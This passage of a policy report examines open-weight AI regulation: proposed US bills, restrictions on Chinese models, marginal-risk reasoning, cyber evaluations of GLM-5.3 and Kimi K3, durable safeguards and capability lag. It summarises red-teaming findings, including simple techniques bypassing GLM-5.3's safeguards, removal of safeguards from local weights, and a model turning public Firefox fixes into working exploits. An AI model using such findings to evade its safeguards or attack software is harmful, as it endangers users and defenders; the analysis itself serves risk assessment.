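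Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rules for open weights in their comparison, but even identical rules would affect open and closed models differently. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could approve a closed model provisionally and withdraw approval if something went wrong. It couldn't recall an open model after release, so a careful regulator would probably ask for more evidence before approving one. Similarly, an emergency order under the SAFE AI Act to halt a hosted model would stop people using it, but for a published model it would only stop new downloads from places the government can reach.

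The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a stranger fine-tunes an open model into an agent that damages a hospital's network. If the modified version still counts as the developer's model, publishing weights could expose a small company to claims it could never pay. If it doesn't, the hospital may be unable to find anyone to sue. Under either interpretation, open and closed developers would have different incentives.

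Rules about incidents and security also suit closed developers better than open ones. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer June draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have required large developers to publish a framework covering several topics, including how they protect their model weights and decide on deployment. A developer that plans to publish its weights needs to protect them only until release. Under the draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing harm, which gives developers a reason to report near misses, but an open developer without usage logs will hear about few of them.

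The three bills would place different demands on small developers. Under the MONITOR Act, a small laboratory that trained a covered model would need both a verification organisation and the regulator to accept its evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, it would have to admit government evaluators and meet government standards, even before using the model internally. The original FRONTIER Act would have spared it the heaviest duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that bill focused on a "handful of companies". Sorting by company size protects start-ups, but a small company that cheaply made a dangerous model could also avoid the heaviest duties, and falling compute needs make that more likely.

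The bills differ most over who bears the burden of proof. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. In June, Commerce took Fable 5 offline with a letter, without first proving anything to a judge, which gives some support to this argument. The draft's wording on state laws would have overridden some of them. Anthropic called it "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

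The word "imminent" would be a particular problem for open weights. Someone may need months after publication to strip out a model's safeguards and plan an attack, so the harm may not be imminent on release day, which is the last time a court could prevent it. After an inconclusive result like Wren's first test, a regulator could withhold approval under the MONITOR Act, but under Anthropic's draft the government would almost certainly lose in court.

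However, there is a constitutional argument for something closer to Anthropic's procedure. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. If courts applied the same rule to weights, a law that made developers prove safety before publishing would be hard to defend. A closed model might be easier to regulate, because its developer is selling a service rather than publishing anything. American law could then be stricter on closed models than on open ones, even though regulators can still switch off a closed model after its release and can't do the same with an open one.

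None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* recorded its status. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Meanwhile, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so these audits may begin before any law defines what auditors should look for.

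### The proposed restrictions on Chinese models

The bills mainly concern American developers, while the most capable open-weight models come mostly from China. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the Trump administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

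An Entity List entry would have been much narrower than a ban. It restricts what Americans can send to a company, such as chips or software, but does not by itself stop them from using what the company has already published. A listing might make it harder for Moonshot to train Kimi K4, but an American bank could keep running K3.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 exempted open models only if US companies made them. This protected American open-weight developers, such as Nvidia, and left Chinese models to be dealt with separately. Three months later, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) still treated a ban as hypothetical in *Where the Weight Lies*, published in *Lawfare*, asking what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

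The US government could reach some users. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that people download open weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could bind all of these companies. The article compares such a ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which do some good even though criminals break them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work after a model is published if they act at the right chokepoints.

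A ban would work best on large models and law-abiding businesses. Kimi K3 needs so much hardware that nearly all its American users rent from a host, and the government could order hosts to stop offering it. A small model can run on a laptop without a host. People could download it from a Chinese site or copy it from a friend, and the government would have to inspect private computers to find it. A ban would also do much less to stop an attacker abroad, who can use servers outside the United States.

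A ban on Chinese models would be harder to apply to modified versions of them. Perplexity has fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1, and Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that it had built Composer 2, a model it sells to customers, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the ban covered such models, it would hit American products, and investigators would have to work out which models were derived from Chinese ones after developers had renamed and retrained them. Exempting modified models would make the ban easy to evade, since a small amount of fine-tuning would make a banned model legal.

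Commerce has banned foreign software before. In 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program in the United States or updating it for American customers. The ban was effective because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates. Downloaded weights keep working without further contact with the developer, so a ban on dealings with Moonshot would not have the same effect. The government would have to forbid people from using the file itself.

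American export law has a similar gap, because it generally does not cover information that is already public. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to control foreigners' access to two hosted models whose weights never left Anthropic. The law thus gives the government more ways to interfere with closed models, which it could monitor most easily, than with openly released ones, which nobody can recall.

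A ban would also have to serve a clear purpose. If officials fear that attackers will use Chinese models, barring American companies from using them would not stop the attackers, as Amodei pointed out in July. If they fear hidden flaws in software that runs hospitals or power stations, a rule for those buyers would be enough. Protecting American developers' investment, the motive Uren describes, would justify a broad ban, but it would hurt the American businesses that use the cheaper models. Brookings considers policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest threat to American leadership in AI, which suggests that funding competitors to Kimi and Qwen would be a better response than banning those models.

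### Countries that build on other people's weights

Beijing could also restrict access to the same models. On 8 July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026). On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI at a conference in Shanghai. Many listeners took this as a promise to keep publishing weights, but in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

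In October China proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted them as Beijing "making clear that it can" cut off the supply of open models, not as a decision to do so. If publishing weights where foreigners can download them counts as an export, a licensing office in Beijing would control much of the world's supply of open models. It could allow small models and hold back the best, creating a tiered system that foreign users had no part in designing.

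Those users include governments. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the October proposal as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build and run AI on its own terms. Researchers including Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon of CNAS have compiled an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. As *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports, 50 of these projects are building language models, and 40 of the 50 disclose how:

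| How the project builds its model | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 17 |
| On an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| Both | 4 |

More than half of the projects that disclose their method depend at least partly on weights someone else trained. Not all of these weights are Chinese, since a government could also start from Llama or a Mistral model. But the Centre for Future Generations finds that DeepSeek and Qwen now dominate the use of open-weight models worldwide, and warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted them uncritically.

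*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms, in which the supplier gains control through everything it sells alongside the product. The comparison fits a ministry that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud and hires Alibaba's engineers. It is weaker for a ministry that runs Qwen in its own data centre, because that ministry can switch suppliers and keep the model, while a telecoms network cannot move to another company's equipment so easily.

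Losing access to future open models would also be less abrupt than losing a hosted one. When Commerce acted against Fable 5 in June, foreign customers lost the model the same day. If China stopped publishing any models tomorrow, a government that had built its public services on Qwen could still run them unchanged next year. As its model gradually fell behind, the government would have to pay for a closed one, find another open developer or train its own. Seventeen of the projects in the index are already training models from scratch, though the count does not show how good those models are.

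A country can prepare for this fairly cheaply by keeping verified copies of the models it uses, along with the data and code it used to adapt them, so that it can move to a new base model. It can also avoid models with restrictive licences like K3's. It would still depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing for the next frontier model. In 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese models to keep them out of the US, while Chinese officials considered restricting the same models to stop them from leaving China.

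## How much safety a restriction buys, and for how long

When Washington, Beijing or the developer restricts a model, hospitals, start-ups and researchers wait longer for a useful tool, or never get it. Whether the restriction is worth it depends on how much harm it prevents, which depends on how soon somebody else publishes a model that is just as good.

### Comparing a world with the release and one without

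Marginal risk is a difference between two estimates:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The estimate of risk without the release has to account for everything attackers can already use, such as older models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. A dangerous model can therefore have a low marginal risk if attackers already have something equally good.

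Suppose criminals carry out 10 serious cyberattacks a year with existing tools. The first open-weight model with strong hacking skills raises this to 16. A second, equally skilled model raises it only to 16.5, because most people who wanted such a model already have one. The first model's marginal risk is 6 attacks a year and the second's is half an attack, though either could do the same damage if it were the only one available.

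If the first developer keeps its weights private and a rival publishes an equally capable model five months later, the restriction prevents five months' worth of the extra attacks, or about 2.5. It prevents more than that only if people use the five months to make attacks harder.

If a rule allows each new model to add up to 10 percent to the risk from existing models, five releases in a row by different developers can raise the risk by 61 percent without anyone breaking the rule. A regulator could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a certain date.

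*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's careful attempt to measure marginal risk before publishing GPT-OSS in August 2025. The researchers assumed that attackers would retrain the model, so they retrained it themselves, trying to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests.

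Even after this training, GPT-OSS did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. This comparison shows roughly how dangerous GPT-OSS was. How much danger its release would add depends on how it compared with the open-weight models then available. It was slightly better than them at biology, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially.

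OpenAI tried to make GPT-OSS very dangerous and failed, which is fairly reassuring because OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But it used only methods available in 2025, and people can keep trying new ones for as long as copies of the model exist.

### What testers found in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 had almost matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of ordinary computer tasks, so its general skill poorly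 predicted its hacking skill.

A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test but trailed both on ExploitBench. The comparison with Fable 5 may overstate GLM-5.3's relative strength, because Fable's safeguards pass many hacking requests to a weaker model.

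Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large step up for open-weight models. In September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable of these models. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

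Anthropic published the most alarming assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was very good at building complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never got past those on Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

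Anthropic sells a closed rival to GLM-5.3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had already accused the company in July of using safety to defend its business. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute also found much the same as Anthropic about GLM-5.3's skill at hacking, so that finding doesn't depend on Anthropic. But the comparison of safeguards comes from Anthropic alone and covers only the techniques its testers tried. Amazon's researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards in June.

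The figures for GLM-5.3's safeguards also matter less than they seem to, because people who run the model on their own machines can bypass those safeguards, as CAISI noted in its report on the earlier GLM-5.2. Better safeguards would have hindered casual users and people using a hosted copy more than a skilled group with the weights.

### An experiment with Firefox

Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do against real software. When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source program, they often publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Security researchers call the time between the two the patch gap. During it, anyone who reads the correction can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Doing so used to take considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted model.

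In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out. The model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, and succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

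Those figures leave out the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including on a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. An attacker who copied the approach would also have to do much of this preparation, but only once.

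None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, stopped it. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could do the same. This weakens the hope that hosts could police large open-weight models that few attackers can run at home.

### Whether the alarm was justified

A few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about such models had been exaggerated. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert replied that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little seemed to have changed. He thought that publishing Mythos in April would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating an existing problem rather than creating a new kind of danger.

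A rush of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed in late October, including one in GitLab, a service many programmers use to store code. Some people called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He also noted that the Firefox attack was only one stage of a crime, because an attacker still has to get victims to visit the page.

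The quiet September and the busy October are both weak evidence about GLM-5.3. Attackers need time to prepare, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. But a surge in disclosed vulnerabilities may be partly good news, because defenders often find and report them.

It is also hard to infer from September what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. By September, the members of Project Glasswing had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws for five months. If GLM-5.3 caused little damage, their head start may be part of the reason, and they would not have had it with an April release.

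GLM-5.3 may not have been as good as Mythos Preview, either. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The scores come from an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct attacks. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch AI had also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

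Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, is a better test of Lambert's argument. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. These ranges have stronger defences than the older ones, including real-time antivirus software and patched machines. On one range, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few tries, the difference could easily be luck. Neither model completed the hardest range.

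Moonshot thus went from being well behind the leading American models in July to matching June's Mythos 5 by the end of the year. A reassuring test of one open-weight model can be very weak evidence about its successor a few months later.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Monitoring and filters protect only hosted models, and people with the weights can often undo safety training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to publish models that never learned the dangerous material or have had it thoroughly removed.

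The simplest way to make an open model's safeguards last is to filter its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then simulated an attack by training the models on such material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

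However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, so a model that searches the web might find and use what filtering had removed. Also, 300 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions that developers use to train large models, so the experiment shows that filtering can stop an attacker with a modest budget, but not whether it could stop a government.

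Another method is modular training, which tries to confine a type of knowledge to one part of the model so that the developer can leave that part out. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned research on this method by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The method would suit tiered access well because a developer could train one model, give the complete version to vetted biologists, and publish a version without the dangerous part.

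Earlier research with a similar aim shows some promise on a small scale. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia so that most of its knowledge of biology went into particular weights, which they then deleted. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of unlearning. This is an improvement, but seven times a small amount of training may still be feasible. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on a model hundreds or thousands of times larger to show that the method works for the models that worry governments.

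A recent preprint found no safeguard that withstands every kind of tampering, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A safeguard can still be useful if it makes an attack harder, provided that regulators ask how hard it is to remove and not just whether the model refuses.

Removing dangerous knowledge seems harder for hacking than for biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. AISI still found that the model matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges and refused none of the tasks, though it might have done even better with the missing data. Finding a bug to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack it, so a developer can't easily remove one ability and keep the other. By contrast, a model can help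 with most biology, and nearly all other work, without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If safeguards don't last, the safety gained by restricting closed models depends on the capability lag between them and open-weight models. Researchers measure this lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases, so the result depends on the test they use.

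In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to problems for people with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

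AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The larger gap might mean that open-weight models are worse at long projects than at single tasks. But AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and a model that gets stuck may lack either a hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan.

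Lyptus Research instead estimated how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Using 291 tasks, it found that open models were about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reports. The length of task that the best models could handle had also been doubling about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks roughly half as long.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, less than the six to seven months it found for hacking. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. The model matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. It is therefore unclear whether open-weight developers catch up faster in hacking or in other skills.

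| What the researchers measured | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Combined hacking benchmarks (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
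| Length of hacking task (Lyptus Research) | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| Attacks on better-defended networks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, from Mythos 5 in June to the weights in November |

These estimates are less precise than they look. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a given score often does so with a little luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck, which makes the lag look longer. Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

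Price also matters, because an attacker or defender with a fixed budget can run a cheaper model for longer. At advertised prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so the same budget would cover nearly twice as many attempts with the open model.

The lag also measures only how old a closed model was when an open one caught up with it, while defenders need to know how soon an open model will catch up with today's best closed one. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since caught up with Mythos 5, and AISI now thinks the gap has "broadly held".

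By restricting Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic gave its partners an estimated lead of a little under five months if GLM-5.3 matched the model, as Anthropic suggested. If no open-weight model matched it until Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lead was about seven months.

### What defenders could do with six months

The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer builds a model that can find 1,200 serious flaws in widely used software, and gives it only to defenders, who find 200 flaws a month. After six months, another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, and attackers immediately use it against any flaw that is still open. If the first developer had published its own model at the start, attackers could have used all 1,200.

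Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Suppose this always takes the same time, the repair delay. The defenders then close in time only those flaws that they found early enough:

flaws closed in time = flaws found per month × (months of lead − months of repair delay)

If the delay is as long as the lead or longer, the number is zero.

| Repair delay | Flaws closed with a six-month lead | Flaws closed with a four-month lead |
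|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1,100 | 700 |
| One month | 1,000 | 600 |
| Three months | 600 | 200 |
| Six months | 0 | 0 |

The restriction prevents most of the possible damage when the repair delay is two weeks, but only postpones the damage when the delay is six months. In the middle of the table, cutting the repair delay by a month prevents as much damage as restricting the model for another month, without denying anyone access.

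Finding flaws faster would not help if software maintainers are already overloaded. If they can fix only 50 flaws a month, they will fix at most 300 in six months, whether the model finds 200 a month or 2,000. Glasswing's results for open-source software looked more like this, since by early November maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

The patch gap makes things worse. Suppose the three-month delay is two months to write and publish a fix and one month for it to reach users. When the open model appears, 600 flaws are closed, 400 have no published fix, and 200 have a published fix that users haven't installed. Attackers can learn about those 200 just by reading the fixes.

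Attackers may not need an equal model for those 200. GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox by reading fixes, which is easier than searching a whole browser for an unknown flaw. A weaker open-weight model that arrives after four months could therefore exploit recently fixed flaws while defenders still have two months of their lead. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shortening the time between test versions and general release. Firefox and Chrome now send updates weekly, but GLM-5.3's attack took less than two days.

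The example also assumes that the restricted model reaches everyone who needs it. If half of the flaws are in software whose owners don't have access, nobody looks for those flaws during the lead, and every figure in the table falls by half. A developer can lose much of the benefit of a restriction by giving access to too few software owners.

Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for about two weeks before publishing the weights. By the formula, this lead would have been too short to fix any flaw with a repair delay of two weeks or more. The partners could still have used the time to learn the model's attack methods and watch for them.

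### Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

Amodei and the signatories of the July letter on open weights disagreed about whether broad access favours defenders. The answer may depend on the danger, because hacking and biology differ in who the defenders are and how quickly they can act.

**Hacking.** Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few companies. There are far more such teams than any developer could vet, and an open-weight model is available immediately in an emergency, as Hugging Face found in July. Open models are also cheap. On tasks both models could always solve, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

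Attackers get the same low price, however, and have an easier job. They need only one working flaw, while defenders have to find and fix every serious one and then persuade users to install the updates. But defenders have the full source code of their own products, can scan a program before releasing it, and can protect everyone who updates by fixing a shared component once. Lambert thinks open models help keep the two sides in balance. Ament and colleagues, despite their success with Firefox, decline to say which side open-weight models will favour overall.

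The balance probably depends on how quickly each kind of software can be fixed. A company that runs its own website can repair a flaw within hours, so it benefits from any model that finds the flaw first, open or closed. A hospital may use a scanner for ten years, and the manufacturer may rarely update its software. An open-weight model can show an attacker how to break into the scanner, but the hospital can do little with the same knowledge except disconnect the machine. Publishing such a model could make most websites safer while putting most hospitals at greater risk.

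**Biology.** Amodei's point that vaccines take years matters most here. His best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid vaccines unusually fast. In the example's terms, the repair delay is several years and the lead is several months. Restricting a closed model would therefore delay an attack but leave people no better protected when an equally capable open model appeared.

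Biology also has fewer defenders who need the most dangerous knowledge. Millions of people maintain software, but far fewer laboratories and health agencies develop vaccines or monitor outbreaks, and a developer or government could vet many of them. Keeping a biologically dangerous model closed therefore hinders defenders less than keeping a capable hacking model closed. It would still hinder some, particularly small laboratories in countries where no one on the access list knows them.

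The evidence that open-weight models are dangerous is much weaker for biology, though. Researchers can let a model attack a copy of Firefox, but they can't ethically test whether it helps someone release a virus, so they rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model can't supply. AISI warns that its hacking measurements don't cover other abilities, so the capability lag in biology could be longer or shorter than five months.

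Howard's proposal to secure laboratories and DNA printers would probably take years to carry out, so a few months' lead would also do little to help it. But filtering training data has worked best so far in biology, and keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models would give governments more time than restricting a closed model.

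## Whether restricted access entrenches incumbents, and what design could change

If a restricted model gives defenders a few months' lead over attackers, it also gives the organisations on the access list a few months' lead over their competitors. That lead entrenches incumbents only if it makes them harder to displace. The incumbents here are the developers that build the best models and the large companies that use them first. Restrictions could protect them in four ways: chosen firms get better models early, large developers can afford compliance more easily, official approval may steer customers towards those who have it, and whoever controls access can refuse or withdraw it.

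### What early access did for Glasswing's partners

Early access would entrench the chosen firms if it gave them an advantage, such as new customers, that lasted after others got an equally good model. The best evidence so far is about security, not sales. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software vulnerabilities to study 13 firms: Glasswing's launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. It compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Relative to that group, disclosures of flaws in the 13 firms' products more than doubled, and the firms took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

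Mythos Preview is the most likely cause of the rise in flaw disclosures by Anthropic's partners. The rise began in March, when many of them were already using the model. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under stricter rules, but those rules date from 2021, and Mosk found no sign that China had tightened them in the spring.

The benefit to the partners' customers is less clear. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4 percent, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws in one period and 14 of 2,800 in the next, the share drops from 1.4 to 0.5 percent, but customers face just as many exploited flaws.

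The partners' lead also seems to have shrunk as access widened. Disclosures by other non-Chinese firms rose, most of all after Glasswing expanded in June, though publicly available models were improving as well. Chinese firms saw no comparable rise. The partners seem to have had a temporary advantage over firms that gained access later and a longer one over firms that could not get access. Some outsiders also benefited from the search of open-source code, because a fix protects everyone who installs it. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 high or critical flaws in that search by the time of Anthropic's first update. Mosk's data do not show whether any partner won business from a competitor.

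A developer could also use access to favour its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models foreclosure, in which a supplier weakens its rivals by giving them worse access to something they need. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, competes with tools that other companies build on Claude. The paper suggests checking whether Claude Code gets faster responses, more features or higher input limits than comparable outside tools. It also mentions that Glasswing's partners included Google and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's direct competitors, which counts against foreclosure in that case.

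### Who can afford to comply

A safety test costs about the same whether the developer is large or small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu on Executive Order 14409, proposes outside assessors who would carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first and cost the government $20–50 million a year once established. Dividing the annual cost by the number of evaluations gives a rough price of $0.7 million to $3.3 million each.

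Suppose developers had to pay $2 million themselves to test each model. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 4 percent of it on one test, and a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent. Whether the expense would keep anyone out of the market depends on the company's other costs. An economist whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) thought that worries about regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. The test would add 0.2 percent to the cost of such a run, but 40 percent to the cost of a $5 million run. Compliance costs therefore matter most to developers who find a cheap way to build a capable model, and those developers are the most likely to displace the leaders.

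Good evidence of entrenchment would be small developers delaying or abandoning models after a rule took effect, while similar developers not covered by the rule did not. It is too early to have such evidence. American reviews are voluntary, and European regulators have been able to fine developers only since August. In 2026, smaller American developers complained mainly that they had not seen the government's review framework. If some of them give up, the price of chips could easily be the reason.

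Regulation can also help small firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a regulatory model from finance that has spread to over fifty countries and especially benefited smaller firms that had been at an information disadvantage with regulators. Large AI companies can already call the officials who test their models, so smaller ones would gain more from clear public guidance.

### Whether official approval steers customers

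In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. According to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), the tests take place in classified environments and include versions of the models with some or all safeguards removed. The tests concern national security, not general quality. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said CAISI should publish what it tests for as well as whom it works with.

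Evidence of entrenchment would include contracts or insurance policies that require a government-reviewed model, or sales that shift after a review even though the products have not changed. So far the discussion rests mainly on predictions, such as the fear among open-weight developers that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Customers may also choose the large developers' models simply because they are better.

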